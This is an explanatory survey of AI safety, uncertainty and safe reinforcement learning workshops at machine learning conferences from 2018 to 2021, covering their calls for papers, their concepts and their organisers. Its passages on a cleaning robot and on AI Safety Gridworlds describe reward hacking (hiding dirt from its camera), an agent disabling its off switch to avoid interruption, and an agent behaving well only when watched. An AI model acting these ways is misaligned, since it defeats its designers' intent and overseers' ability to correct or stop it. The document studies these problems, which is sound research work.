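# Robustness, uncertainty and safe reinforcement learning workshops at machine learning conferences, 2018–2021

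## The workshops and the ideas they drew on

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Its researchers publish mainly at annual conferences, of which the most influential are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, abbreviated NIPS until 2018), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). Between 2018 and 2021, much of the safety work at these conferences appeared in workshops, one-day meetings that run alongside the main programme with their own organisers and call for papers.

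Some organisers used the term safety and others used uncertainty, robustness, security or trust, but the problems they described overlapped. People distinguished near-term safety, which concerned faults in systems already in use, from long-term safety, which concerned problems they expected from much more capable systems. The workshops were small. In *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report*, Krakovna (2019) reported that around 100 people attended a workshop she had helped to organise. By comparison, almost 6,000 people attended the whole NIPS conference in 2016 (Krakovna, *AI Safety Highlights from NIPS 2016*, 2016).

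### How a workshop comes about

A workshop starts as a short proposal by volunteers. For its 2019 meeting, ICML (2019) asked them for two pages by 31 January, with a timetable, a list of invited speakers and a note on similar recent events, and promised an answer by 20 February. A committee of 19 researchers reviewed the proposals against nine criteria, including the organisers' expertise, the diversity of the speakers, and room for contributed work and open discussion. A proposal also had to connect with the conference's past workshops while still having a new topic. ICML also wanted workshops to focus more than the main conference on open problems and work across disciplines.

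ICLR was late to adopt workshops on specific topics. Krakovna recalled that before 2019 it had a single track for workshop papers on every subject. ICLR's *Call For Workshop Proposals* (2018) announced the change and set a deadline of 28 October 2018 for a conference the following May. Proposers had to explain why their topic mattered to ICLR, predict the attendance, draft a schedule with keynote speakers and plan the funding. ICLR was especially interested in emerging themes, and its open-ended list of examples included interpretable machine learning, fairness and uncertainty, but not safety as such.

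Once a conference accepts a workshop proposal, the organisers publish a call for papers. SafeML 2019, the ICLR workshop "Safe Machine Learning: Specification, Robustness, and Assurance", had typical rules. Specification means giving a system the right purpose, robustness means making it withstand disturbances, and assurance means monitoring and controlling it. ICLR's *Safe Machine Learning* (2019) set a four-page limit for extended abstracts and a deadline of 22 February 2019. Reviewers saw the authors' names and did not have to read past the fourth page. Decisions were due four weeks after the deadline, and the workshop met on 6 May. Every accepted paper was presented as a poster, with an author there to answer questions, and some authors also gave a talk.

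NeurIPS's *Call for Papers* (2019) set a submission deadline of 22 September and a decision date of 30 September for "Safety and Robustness in Decision-making", the NeurIPS workshop of December 2019 (the Decision workshop). That left eight days for review, which takes months at main conferences. A reviewer could see in that time whether a paper was relevant and sensible, but could hardly check a long proof or rerun an experiment.

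Most workshops also publish no proceedings, the formal volume in which a conference prints its papers. The organisers of the 2018 Uncertainty in Deep Learning workshop noted this above their list of *Accepted Papers*. This suits authors, who can show early work and still send a fuller version elsewhere. The organisers of a federated learning workshop, in NeurIPS's *Workshops* (2019), gave this reason for accepting short versions of papers that a conference was still reviewing. One exception, listed in the programme book of ICML (2019), was a computational biology workshop with published proceedings and a special journal issue to follow. For the safety workshops, a list of accepted papers shows what people were working on but is weak evidence that the results were right.

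These loose rules made workshops useful to people whose subject had no settled place in the main programme. The organisers of *Towards Trustworthy ML*, an ICLR workshop held in April 2020, complained that much work on security and privacy dealt with mathematically convenient problems that were hard to translate into the threats real systems face. They welcomed unconventional ideas, even where a preliminary solution could not match the guarantees of known techniques. It would be hard to get such a paper through a review that compares each new method with the best existing one.

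The main conferences also accepted safety research, however. Krakovna picked out six papers from NIPS 2016 that were relevant to long-term safety. Two were in the main conference and four in workshops, three of those in the same workshop. A year later, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, wrote in *Deep Safety* (2017), its report on that year's NIPS, that near-term safety seemed to be "now mainstream", with long-term safety slowly following. By 2019 safety had also reached the tutorial programme, where conferences teach established material to newcomers, with ICML's *Safe Machine Learning*. The workshops therefore did more to bring together people and papers scattered across the main programme than to get safety research into the conferences.

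### Basic concepts

The research at these meetings concerned two kinds of system, those that label things and those that act.

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. For example, a neural network, which is a model made of layers of simple adjustable units, can take an image of a handwritten digit and return a numeral from 0 to 9. Its training distribution is the population its training examples came from, in this case images of digits paired with the right numerals. Distribution shift is a difference between that population and the one the model is used on. If a hospital trains a model on scans from one machine and then buys a machine from another maker, the images will be slightly different and the model's accuracy may drop, even though the patients are the same. The organisers of ICML's 2020 *Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning Workshop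 (UDL)* listed changes of time, place, hardware and image quality among the shifts they wanted models to handle.

Tran, Snoek and Lakshminarayanan express the same idea in symbols in *Practical Uncertainty Estimation & Out-of-Distribution Robustness in Deep Learning*. Let p(y, x) be the probability that input x occurs with label y. The usual theory of machine learning assumes that p_test(y, x) = p_train(y, x), so a good score on held-out data predicts a good score in use. Under distribution shift, p_test(y, x) ≠ p_train(y, x), and that inference fails. The definition includes both small changes, such as a slightly blurred digit, and inputs of a kind absent from the training data, which researchers call out-of-distribution inputs.

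A classifier's confidence is a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability that its answer is right. The classifier is well calibrated if, for example, about nine in ten of the answers it gives with confidence 0.9 are right. *Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning*, the abstract for the 2019 ICML workshop, gives the example of a digit classifier that receives pictures of cats. The network's only categories are the ten digits, and its ten confidences usually have to add up to one, so it will return a digit and may do so with high confidence. A person who relied on the confidence to decide when to step in would then get no warning.

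An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model err. An attacker might change the pixels in a photograph of a stop sign by amounts too small for a person to notice, so that a classifier labels it a speed limit sign. Distribution shift is unintentional, whereas an attacker searches for the input on which the model performs worst, so a model that handles fog and a dirty lens well can still fail when attacked.

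Reinforcement learning trains agents, which are programs that choose a sequence of actions in an environment. A household robot choosing where to drive is one example. The designer scores what happens with a number called the reward, such as 1 when a cup of coffee reaches the table and 0 otherwise. A policy is a rule that links situations to actions, such as "if the cup is empty, drive to the kitchen." In the simplest version, the goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward, E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T], where r_t is the reward at step t and T is the last step.

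The organisers of a 2018 workshop on safety in reinforcement learning wrote in the programme of UAI (2018) that total reward is sometimes not the only goal. An agent may also need to avoid uncertain outcomes, or to behave in ways that do not surprise the people around it. Part of their concern was that a high average can hide rare but serious failures. For example, a policy that earns 12 on 99 runs out of 100 but crashes on the other, scoring −50, averages 11.38. Training to maximise average reward would therefore favour it over a policy that earns 10 on every run.

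Value alignment means making a system pursue what its designers or users actually want. It concerns cases where the score itself is wrong, unlike the crash example, where the designer scored the crash as bad. Krakovna retold an example from a SafeML paper by David Krueger and colleagues, in which a robot must predict whether its owner will want coffee. The robot could raise its score by waking the owner early in the morning, which would make the prediction easy. It would then do well on the stated objective but badly on the intended one, which researchers call reward hacking or specification gaming.

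### The predecessors of 2016 and 2017

In June 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Jacob Steinhardt and three co-authors published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which recast worries about advanced AI as problems for ordinary machine learning research. The paper illustrates five problems with a cleaning robot. The robot may knock over a vase because that is the quicker way through the room (side effects), or cover a mess so as not to see it (reward hacking). Its owner cannot check every action (scalable oversight). It should not learn about electricity by pushing a wet mop into a socket (safe exploration), and habits from an office may be dangerous on a factory floor (distributional shift). Some of the terms were already in use, but the list gave researchers in different areas a shared vocabulary. By the end of 2016 Krakovna had grouped two NIPS papers under "Safe Exploration" and described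 another as work on scalable oversight, and the topics of the 2019 SafeML workshop included reward hacking, side effects and safe exploration.

"Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild" ran at ICML and NIPS in 2016 and at ICML again in 2017. Its organisers asked under what conditions a system's good record so far is a reason to trust it later. NeurIPS's *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*, the abstract for the 2016 NIPS edition, divided the answer into four parts. Robustness covered attackers, distribution shift, corrupted data and wrong modelling assumptions. Awareness meant noticing that something had changed or that the model's confidence might be wrong. Adaptation meant adjusting to new situations or objectives, and monitoring allowed people to keep track of the system. The organisers also asked how to deploy autonomous systems where human monitoring becomes difficult or infeasible,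 a long-term question in a largely near-term programme. In ICML's *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*, the 2017 organisers kept the first three parts and treated monitoring as one of the human factors that surround all of them.

"Aligned Artificial Intelligence", held at NIPS on 9 December 2017, shifted the focus from systems' reliability to their goals. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Jacob Steinhardt, David Duvenaud, David Krueger and Anca Dragan organised it. Hadfield-Menell, Steinhardt and colleagues argued in *Aligned Artificial Intelligence* that one should expect misaligned incentives among artificial agents because they are common among human ones. The organisers named learning rewards that reflect human preferences as a central challenge, along with reliable engineering and the limited rationality and information of both machines and users. The Future of Life Institute described the event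 as a longer-term version of the "Reliable Machine Learning" workshops. The topics still overlapped, since reliable engineering included distribution shift and adversarial data.

Two talks there gave reasons for treating near-term and long-term work as one subject. Ian Goodfellow, then a prominent researcher on adversarial examples, argued that security research matters for alignment. His argument was roughly that an advanced agent searches for situations with a high reward, so if its reward function is faulty anywhere, a strong enough search is liable to find the fault. The agent would then have found an adversarial example for its own reward function without any attacker. Acting cautiously where it is uncertain would not be enough, because an adversarial example can produce arbitrarily high confidence in a wrong answer. In the second talk, Gillian Hadfield compared a reward function to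 a contract. People who draft contracts cannot foresee every contingency or specify every variable precisely, and the parties exploit the gaps. The Future of Life Institute found the comparison promising but thought the problem looked harder for machines, because people who sign a contract share some common sense and artificial agents at the time did not.

"Inverse Reward Design," a paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at the same conference, is about a designer who writes a reward function with one environment in mind. If that environment contains no lava, the reward function gives no evidence of how the designer wants the agent to treat lava. The agent therefore treats lava-avoiding, lava-indifferent and lava-seeking rewards as equally likely, and chooses a policy that is cautious across all three. The method worked in toy environments, but the Future of Life Institute doubted that the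 results would carry over to complex settings. It also noted that such an agent might avoid everything new, including useful things such as gold.

### The workshops of 2018 to 2021

Two workshops, "Uncertainty in Deep Learning" and "Safety, Risk and Uncertainty in RL", took place on 10 August 2018 at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI), a more specialised meeting than the three big conferences. The larger conferences also held related events that year. ICML hosted the "Joint Workshop on Deep (or Machine) Learning for Safety-Critical Applications in Engineering", and NeurIPS hosted a workshop for researchers in machine learning and computer security.

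The uncertainty workshop then moved to ICML, added robustness to its title and ran there every summer until 2021 as "Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning" (UDL). Balaji Lakshminarayanan, a Google researcher, was an organiser each time from 2018 on. The 2020 workshop was held online because of the pandemic, on 17 or 18 July, and *Call for Papers* (Lakshminarayanan, 2020) extended the submission deadline from 22 May to 14 June. The series was more stable than the other workshop series of the period. In July 2021, *Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning* (Lakshminarayanan, Hendrycks and colleagues) still used the digit classifier and the cat pictures, but had added causal mechanisms to the agenda.

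Work on agents and control had no such regular workshop. Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues organised *Safety and Robustness in Decision-making* at NeurIPS in December 2019. Their stated aim was to guarantee safe interaction with users and good performance despite noise, a changing environment or a wrong model (NeurIPS, 2019). Two years later, Balakrishna, Thananjeyan and colleagues organised a NeurIPS workshop on similar topics, *Safe and Robust Control of Uncertain Systems* (the Control workshop). Marek Petrik of the University of New Hampshire helped to organise both. The main question of the Control workshop was how to design learning and control systems that are both safe and scalable (NeurIPS, 2021).

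The theme of the ICLR workshops changed with their organisers, from safety in general in 2019 to security and privacy in 2020. The 2021 workshop had both "security" and "safety" in its title. In *Security and Safety in Machine Learning Systems*, Chen, Xie and colleagues presented it as a first attempt to join two communities, one that studies worst-case attacks and one that studies constraints such as a self-driving car's duty not to hit pedestrians. But the organisers of SafeML, the 2019 ICLR workshop, had already invited both security and value-alignment researchers.

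| Date | Workshop | Host | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 August 2018 | Uncertainty in Deep Learning | UAI | Whether a network's confidence deserves trust |
| 10 August 2018 | Safety, Risk and Uncertainty in RL | UAI | Agents that must avoid risk as well as earn reward |
| 6 May 2019 | Safe Machine Learning (SafeML 2019) | ICLR, New Orleans | Near-term and long-term safety together |
| 14 June 2019 | Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning (UDL 2019) | ICML, Long Beach | Confidence, unfamiliar inputs, corrupted inputs |
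| 13 December 2019 | Safety and Robustness in Decision-making (Decision workshop 2019) | NeurIPS, Vancouver | Guarantees for systems that make decisions |
| 26 April 2020 | Towards Trustworthy ML | ICLR, online | Security, privacy and fairness |
| 17 or 18 July 2020 | UDL 2020 | ICML, online | As in 2019, with more on benchmarks for shift |
| 7 May 2021 | Security and Safety in Machine Learning Systems | ICLR, online | Attacks on models, and safety constraints |
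| 23 July 2021 | UDL 2021 | ICML, online | As before, with causal mechanisms added |
| 13 December 2021 | Safe and Robust Control of Uncertain Systems (Control workshop 2021) | NeurIPS, online | Learning and control that are scalable and safe |

In 2020 some of the Decision workshop's concerns came up again in two NeurIPS workshops. On 12 December Mankowitz, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues (2020), in *The Challenges of Real World Reinforcement Learning*, asked why reinforcement learning had succeeded mostly where there is a simulator or where real trials are quick and easy. Shie Mannor helped organise both this workshop and the 2019 Decision workshop. On the same day Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, covered agents that learn only from logged data. Part of their case for this approach was that in healthcare, an agent that gathers its own experience by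 trial and error can endanger patients. By 2021 the subject had spread beyond a single workshop. A second NeurIPS meeting that year, on decision-making in robots and other embodied systems, had safe learning in uncertain environments as one of its two themes (NeurIPS, 2021).

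## What the calls for papers defined as safety

Few organisers defined safety outright in their calls for papers, so the topics they listed are the best guide to what they meant by it.

The cleaning robot in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) makes the lists easier to compare. Suppose a similar robot goes wrong in four ways. It sees a glass paperweight, a kind of object that was not in its training data, and labels it rubbish with confidence 0.98. It breaks a vase while trying out new ways of moving. It pushes dirt under a rug because its reward depends on how little dirt its camera sees. And it avoids the person who comes to switch it off, because it gets no reward while it is off. The vase example differs from the one in the paper, where the robot knocks the vase over to save time. Here the robot breaks it by experimenting, so its objective may be fine.

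### SafeML 2019 and its three categories

The SafeML organisers came closest to defining safety, by dividing it into specification, robustness and assurance. The workshop's home page described assurance as covering a system's activity both before and during its operation (ICLR, 2019), so it included checks on a finished model as well as supervision of a running one.

The call published by ICLR listed eleven example topics, three of them under specification. On reward hacking, the organisers asked how to prevent it and how to find the faulty rewards that allow it, and they linked to a list of over 40 examples. On side effects, they wanted incentives that stop an agent from causing needless disruption, without creating new bad incentives. The third topic, fairness, was about keeping historical prejudice and sampling bias out of systems for hiring, lending and criminal risk assessment.

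Robustness covered four topics. Adaptation meant detecting and adjusting to changes in the environment, including deciding how an agent should act in a radically new context. Verification meant proving that a model has a meaningful property, using methods that still work for large models. Worst-case robustness meant showing that a system never fails catastrophically, or limiting the probability that it does. Safe exploration applied the same standard to reinforcement learning agents during training.

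The four assurance topics were interpretability, monitoring, privacy and interruptibility. The organisers described interpretability as a way to find out whether a system is "well specified and robust" before large-scale deployment, so assurance partly meant checking the other two categories. Interruptibility concerned agents that learn to avoid interruption because it reduces their reward. The call covered all four of the robot's faults, under adaptation, safe exploration, reward hacking and interruptibility.

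ICLR credited the three categories to "Ortega et al, 2018", a blog post by Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini. It was the first post on a new safety research blog from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London. Victoria Krakovna announced the blog on 27 September 2018 in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog* (Vika, 2018). She went on to co-organise SafeML, which took place just over seven months later. Ortega and Maini expected their views to change over time.

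Two of the categories, specification and robustness, were older. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), which Ortega and Krakovna co-wrote, had already distinguished them with a test. The paper describes small simulated worlds, on grids of at most ten by ten cells, each with two scoring functions. The agent observes the reward R and learns from it, but never observes the performance function R*, which measures what the designers want. A failure is a robustness problem if R = R*, since the agent then has the right goal, and a specification problem if R ≠ R*.

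One of these worlds contains an off switch. The agent earns 50 for reaching a goal and loses 1 on every step, and a run lasts at most 100 steps. On the direct route, an interruption has a 50% chance of holding the agent in place until the run ends. A longer route passes a button that disables the interruption. If the direct route takes 10 steps and the longer one 15, going direct earns 50 − 10 = 40 half the time and −100 the other half, an average of −30. Pressing the button always earns 50 − 15 = 35, so an agent that maximises R will press it. R* counts only the runs without an interruption, where the direct route earns 40 and the longer one 35, so the direct route is better by that measure.

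Leike and colleagues treated interruptibility as a specification problem, whereas the SafeML organisers put it under assurance. Both placements are reasonable, because the agent resists interruption when its reward is incomplete, but the operator wants to keep control whatever the cause of the fault. The categories partly reflect where a researcher chooses to intervene, so a count of papers by category depends on who sorts them.

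SafeML's list also included interpretability and formal verification, which Leike and colleagues had left out because they were hard to express as gridworlds. It omitted what Leike and colleagues called the absent supervisor problem, in which an agent behaves well only while someone is watching. They compared this to the diesel cars that behaved differently when they detected an emissions test. None of the later calls from UDL, ICLR or NeurIPS described below listed the problem either.

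Amodei and colleagues had defined safety more narrowly. They wrote about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from a wrong objective, a careless learning process or other errors in building the system. They supported work on privacy, security and fairness but treated these as a separate class of problem. The SafeML organisers included fairness and privacy in their definition but did not list scalable oversight. The closest topic was preference learning, which Krakovna included under specification in her later report on the workshop.

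The main addition since the "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild" workshops was specification. The four-part scheme of 2016, which NeurIPS published, included adapting to new objectives but did not cover objectives that were wrong from the start. The three-part version also reached readers outside the conferences. In a brief, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, sorted AI safety problems into the same three categories. CSET limited AI safety to technical solutions and left out matters such as training operators.

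The SafeML organisers also hoped to bring together researchers on near-term and long-term safety and explore where their work overlapped, because they expected many faults of existing systems to get worse as systems improved. For example, a more capable system might find cleverer ways to exploit a badly specified objective. On this view, a robot that hides dirt is an early case of a long-term problem, although panellists at the workshop warned that solutions might not carry over.

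### Uncertainty and robustness, 2018–2021

The organisers of the uncertainty workshops started with a narrower focus. In 2018 they invited work on the "rigorous treatment of uncertainty in deep learning models", which they said mattered most where predictions drive decisions. Distribution shift was one of nine topics, most of which were statistical methods. The list changed considerably over the next two years and then stabilised.

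| Year | What the organisers wanted of models | Topics that entered | Topics that left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | To represent uncertainty accurately | First list | |
| 2019 | To "reliably predict" | Out-of-distribution detection, corrupted and adversarial inputs, open-world recognition, security | Bayesian optimisation, active learning, Gaussian processes, latent-variable models |
| 2020 | To "reliably predict" | Model misspecification, links between unfamiliar and adversarial inputs, new datasets and test protocols | Security, corrupted inputs, applications |
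| 2021 | To be "safely deployed" | None | None |

The 2019 list of topics (ICML, 2019) moved the workshop towards inputs that a model might receive outside the laboratory. It included open-world recognition, the task of classifying things when some belong to categories the model never learned. Security was a separate topic in 2019 but not in 2020. Lakshminarayanan and his fellow organisers still included attacks in the 2020 call, where they listed adversarial changes with changes of time, place and hardware. They thus treated an attacker as one more source of distribution shift, although an attacker, unlike a new camera, can respond to a defence. They removed applications from the list of topics but kept them among the areas they wanted to understand better.

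In 2021 the organisers added causal mechanisms to those areas. A robot might learn that anything on the floor is rubbish, because that was usually true in training, and then mistake a dropped paperweight for rubbish. A model that had learned what makes something rubbish should cope better. On ICML's conference page, the organisers referred to mechanisms that "can guarantee robustness" to distribution shift, but on the workshop's own site (ICML, 2021) they aimed only to improve it. The weaker wording is easier to defend, since a guarantee would require that the model has found the right mechanism and that the shift leaves this mechanism intact.

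The 2021 organisers were also the first in the series to use any form of the word "safety" in their description. They wanted models to be "safely deployed" in open environments, whereas the 2019 and 2020 organisers had wanted models to "reliably predict" there. The nine topics were the same as in 2020, apart from the examples of different types of uncertainty, so safe deployment seems to have meant roughly what reliable prediction had meant the year before. The organisers reused most of their text each year, and the new phrase may have been a small edit that didn't reflect a change of view.

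The organisers did not list wrong objectives among their topics or technical areas in any of the four years. "Model misspecification" refers to a model whose statistical assumptions do not fit the data, not to a wrong objective. Good confidence estimates would not stop the robot from hiding dirt, because it could be 99% confident, and correct, that the rug will keep the dirt out of the camera's view. Such estimates could help the robot stay away from an unfamiliar vase, but the organisers mentioned robotics only as an application and did not list safe exploration.

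### Decisions, attacks and control

The organisers of the 2019 Decision workshop were mainly interested in what a system does, unlike the UDL organisers. They gave two meanings of safety among the six research challenges in their call for papers. A policy could be safe relative to a baseline, meaning it has a certain level of performance, or safe relative to undesirable situations, meaning it avoids them. Both kinds of safety had to hold even though the designer is unsure how the environment works.

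One natural way to write the first meaning, safety relative to a baseline, is J(π) ≥ J(π₀), where J(π) is the expected total reward of a new policy π and π₀ is the policy already in use. Suppose the robot's old policy cleans properly and earns a reward of 40 a day, while a new one hides dirt and earns 60. The new policy is safe by this definition, because J measures the reward that the designer wrote down. It also passes the second test unless someone has listed hidden dirt as an undesirable situation. Neither definition would rule out reward hacking without further work on the objective.

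The call also covered learning and testing policies. The organisers asked how an agent can explore safely and update its model of the environment, a challenge the broken vase illustrates. They also invited work on off-policy evaluation, which uses records of one policy to estimate how a new one would perform. For example, a designer could use logs of the robot's old route to judge a new route before the robot drives it.

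The same organisers called robustness "an overused term with too many different meanings" and asked how to measure it and how it relates to risk. They also complained that existing robust methods prepare for the worst case and give up too much performance. Suppose the robot does not know whether a floor is dry, damp or wet. One policy scores 9, 9 and 2 in the three cases, and another scores 3 in each. A worst-case method picks the second policy because its lowest score is 3 rather than 2, even though it scores 6 points lower than the first when the floor is dry or damp. Whether that is too cautious depends on how likely a wet floor is and how bad a score of 2 would be in practice.

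The 2021 ICLR workshop on security and safety started instead from the contrast between worst-case attacks and safety constraints. Chen and colleagues treated safety as a set of constraints, which works well when a designer can write the rules in advance. This approach is harder to apply to a trick such as hiding dirt, because a designer would only think to forbid it after imagining it or seeing it happen. The organisers also hoped to reduce the risk of unintended behaviour in sophisticated models, which is closer to that problem.

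Their call for papers listed seven topics, a wider range than the contrast between attacks and constraints suggests. The first three were attacks, defences and the theory of adversarial machine learning. Formal verification and interpretability were also listed, as they had been at SafeML. The last two were "AI safety for real-world deployment" and "Futuristic concerns about AI safety", neither of which was explained, so a researcher with a paper on reward hacking would have had to guess which applied. The word "futuristic" also separated long-term problems from current ones more than the SafeML organisers had, since they presented long-term problems as worse versions of existing ones.

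Balakrishna and colleagues returned to agents in the Control workshop at the end of 2021. Their examples of harm were an online retailer recommending dangerous products, a social media platform spreading misinformation and a household robot colliding with people. They wanted agents to identify unsafe behaviour and learn to avoid it. Their seven topics included safe exploration, off-policy evaluation, offline learning and the use of control theory to design provably safe controllers. These four were close to the Decision workshop's interests or to the new work on logged data. A fifth topic was learning with a human in the loop.

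The remaining two topics dealt more directly with objectives. One was how to convey undesirable behaviours to an agent so that it can learn new tasks safely. The other was how to keep methods scalable while making them robust to uncertainty in both reward functions and how a system behaves. Co-organiser Marek Petrik included shorter versions of both topics in his notice to a reinforcement learning mailing list (Marek (2021), in *CfP*). The Decision workshop's organisers had mentioned uncertainty about the model and the environment, but not about the reward.

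Uncertainty about the reward can change what a robot does. Suppose a cleaning robot considers two reward functions equally likely, one that rewards a floor that looks clean and one that rewards a floor that is clean. Hiding dirt earns 10 under the first and 0 under the second, an average of 5. Vacuuming takes longer and earns 8 under both, so the robot vacuums. This only helps if the second reward function is among the candidates, so someone has to include it or give the robot a way to learn it.

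### The cleaning robot and the five calls

The table shows which calls would have invited a paper on each of the robot's faults. "Yes" means the organisers named the problem or a very similar one, "possibly" means a broader heading could have included it, and "no" means none of the topics were close to it.

| Fault | SafeML 2019 | UDL 2019–2021 | Decision workshop 2019 | ICLR security and safety 2021 | Control workshop 2021 |
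|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misidentifies a new object with high confidence | Yes: adaptation | Yes: out-of-distribution detection, calibration | Possibly: model uncertainty | Possibly: real-world deployment | Possibly: uncertain environments |
| Breaks a vase while exploring | Yes: safe exploration | No | Yes: safe exploration | Possibly: real-world deployment | Yes: safe exploration |
| Hides dirt to raise its reward | Yes: reward hacking | No | No | Possibly: futuristic concerns | Yes: undesirable behaviours, uncertain rewards |
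| Resists being switched off | Yes: interruptibility | No | No | Possibly: futuristic concerns | Possibly: undesirable behaviours |

Only the SafeML organisers named all four problems, and they ran their workshop once. Researchers who worked on unfamiliar inputs could submit to UDL every summer from 2019 to 2021, and its topic list was written for such papers. Only the SafeML organisers asked for work on interruptibility by name. This difference in opportunities matters more than any single "no" in the table, because all the organisers left their lists open and a determined author could have submitted almost anything.

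Submissions could be quite different from the topics listed in a call. None of SafeML's eleven topics mentioned adversarial examples by name, yet Krakovna reported that half of the near-term submissions were about them. The 2021 UDL programme included a poster titled "Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning", although objectives were not on the workshop's list of topics. A call is also not good evidence of what its organisers believed. They wrote as a group and wanted to attract submissions, so they had reasons to choose broad wording, and a topic may have been listed because one organiser hoped to hear about it.

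## Who organised, reviewed, spoke at and paid for the workshops

The people who wrote the calls for papers also chose the reviewers and speakers. Thirty-two people filled the 43 organiser positions at SafeML 2019, the three UDL workshops, the Decision workshop, the 2021 ICLR workshop on security and safety, and the Control workshop. Seven of them organised more than one of these workshops.

### Organisers and their employers

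University researchers held at least 25 of the 43 organiser places, and company researchers held 15. Twelve of the 15 company places went to people at Google or DeepMind, which had the same parent company. None of the organisers listed a safety nonprofit as their employer.

| Workshop | Company laboratories | Universities | No employer given |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeML 2019 | 4: Chiappa, Krakovna, Uesato, Jiang (DeepMind) | 4: Garriga-Alonso, Weller (Cambridge), Trask (Oxford), Heinze-Deml (ETH Zurich) | 0 |
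| UDL 2019 | 3: Lakshminarayanan (DeepMind), Gilmer (Google Brain), Yixuan Li (Facebook AI) | 2: Hendrycks (UC Berkeley), Dietterich (Oregon State) | 0 |
| UDL 2020 | 2: Lakshminarayanan, Snoek (Google Brain) | 3: Yixuan Li (Wisconsin), Hendrycks (UC Berkeley), Dietterich (Oregon State) | 0 |
| UDL 2021 | 4: Lakshminarayanan, Snoek (Google Brain), Chiappa (DeepMind), Nowozin (Microsoft Research) | 3: Yixuan Li (Wisconsin), Hendrycks (UC Berkeley), Dietterich (Oregon State) | 0 |
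| Decision workshop 2019 | 2: Chow (Google Research), Ghavamzadeh (Facebook AI Research) | 3: Mannor (Technion), Petrik (New Hampshire), Yue (Caltech) | 0 |
| ICLR security and safety 2021 | 0 | 4: Xie (UC Santa Cruz), Song (UC Berkeley), Bo Li (Illinois), Zhao (Carnegie Mellon) | 3: Chen, Shafahi, Goldstein |
| Control workshop 2021 | 0 | 6: Balakrishna, Thananjeyan, Brown (UC Berkeley), Herbert (UC San Diego), Petrik (New Hampshire), Zeilinger (ETH Zurich) | 0 |

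Most of these affiliations come from the workshops' own announcements, such as ICLR's *SafeML2019* (2019), the NeurIPS (2019) call for the Decision workshop, and Marek Petrik's notice for the Control workshop. Two of the lists gave only names. For UDL 2020, announced in Lakshminarayanan's *ICML 2020 Workshop on Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning* (2020), the table uses a Berkeley Lab speaker page and the list ICML published the following year. For the 2021 ICLR workshop, grant records give the universities of Xie and Song, and announcements for other meetings, by KDD (2021) and in visionlist's *Call for Papers and Participation of challenges with $100K*, give those of Bo Li and Zhao.

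The call for UDL 2019 from ICML (2019) listed Yixuan Li at Facebook AI, but the workshop's website described her as an incoming assistant professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Counting her as a university researcher would turn a three-to-two company majority into a university majority.

Half of the SafeML organisers worked at DeepMind and none of the Control organisers worked at a company, yet both groups invited work on wrong or uncertain objectives. The UDL and Decision organisers, who came from both companies and universities, did not invite such work. The sample is too small to rule out an effect of organisers' employers, but it provides no evidence that company researchers kept difficult questions about objectives off the agenda.

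Employers' commercial interests are similarly hard to detect. Chow and Ghavamzadeh worked for Google and Facebook, which both rank content for their users, and the Decision workshop's call listed recommendation systems among its applications. But the Control organisers, who all worked at universities, also gave online retail and social media as examples.

SafeML is the workshop most likely to have been influenced by an employer. Its three categories came from a DeepMind blog post, and four of its eight organisers worked at DeepMind. DeepMind may have wanted to promote its own view of safety, or colleagues may just have reused a convenient scheme. An affiliation shows which ideas and people an organiser had easy access to, but not who proposed a topic or whether an employer asked for it.

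### People who connected the workshops

Yixuan Li, Lakshminarayanan, Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich organised UDL in all three years, which helps to explain why its call changed so little after 2020. Justin Gilmer left the organising team after 2019 but returned as an invited speaker in 2020. Silvia Chiappa, who had helped to organise SafeML, and Sebastian Nowozin joined the UDL organisers in 2021. The call added causal mechanisms that year, and one of the newcomers may have suggested them.

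Adrian Weller connected SafeML with the earlier workshops, as he had helped to organise "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild" at NIPS in 2016. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, another organiser of that workshop, was involved for longer. He helped to run the alignment workshop in 2017, gave an invited talk at SafeML, and took part in a panel and a debate at the Control workshop in December 2021.

Like Petrik, Shie Mannor and Daniel Brown took part in both the Decision and Control workshops. Mannor, who organised the Decision workshop with Petrik and others, was a speaker and panellist at the Control workshop in 2021. Brown presented work at the Decision workshop and then helped to organise the Control workshop. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues also listed Victoria Krakovna as a presenter in 2019, seven months after SafeML, so at least one person from the alignment side attended a workshop whose call did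 not mention wrong objectives.

Some of the Decision organisers had been working together for years. Yinlam Chow, Mohammad Ghavamzadeh and Petrik had written a 2016 paper on safe policy improvement, which Chow cited in slides on the Los Alamos National Laboratory website. The slides, which seem to date from late 2018, grouped safety problems under headings including "Safety w.r.t. Baseline" and "Safety w.r.t. Environment Constraints". These closely match the two meanings of safety in the workshop's call. By 2019 the three co-authors worked for different employers, so their shared research explains the definition better than any one employer's wishes would. They also invited Marco Pavone of Stanford, who had written a paper on risk-sensitive imitation learning with Chow and Ghavamzadeh.

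The Control workshop grew out of a network around UC Berkeley. Three of its organisers worked there, and a fourth, Sylvia Herbert, had been there when she co-organised an earlier robotics workshop, *Robust autonomy* (Senanayake, Herbert and Bajcsy, 2019). Claire Tomlin, a Berkeley specialist in the safety analysis of control systems, advised the 2019 workshop and was a panellist at the Control workshop. Andrea Bajcsy, who co-organised the 2019 workshop, reviewed papers for the Control workshop.

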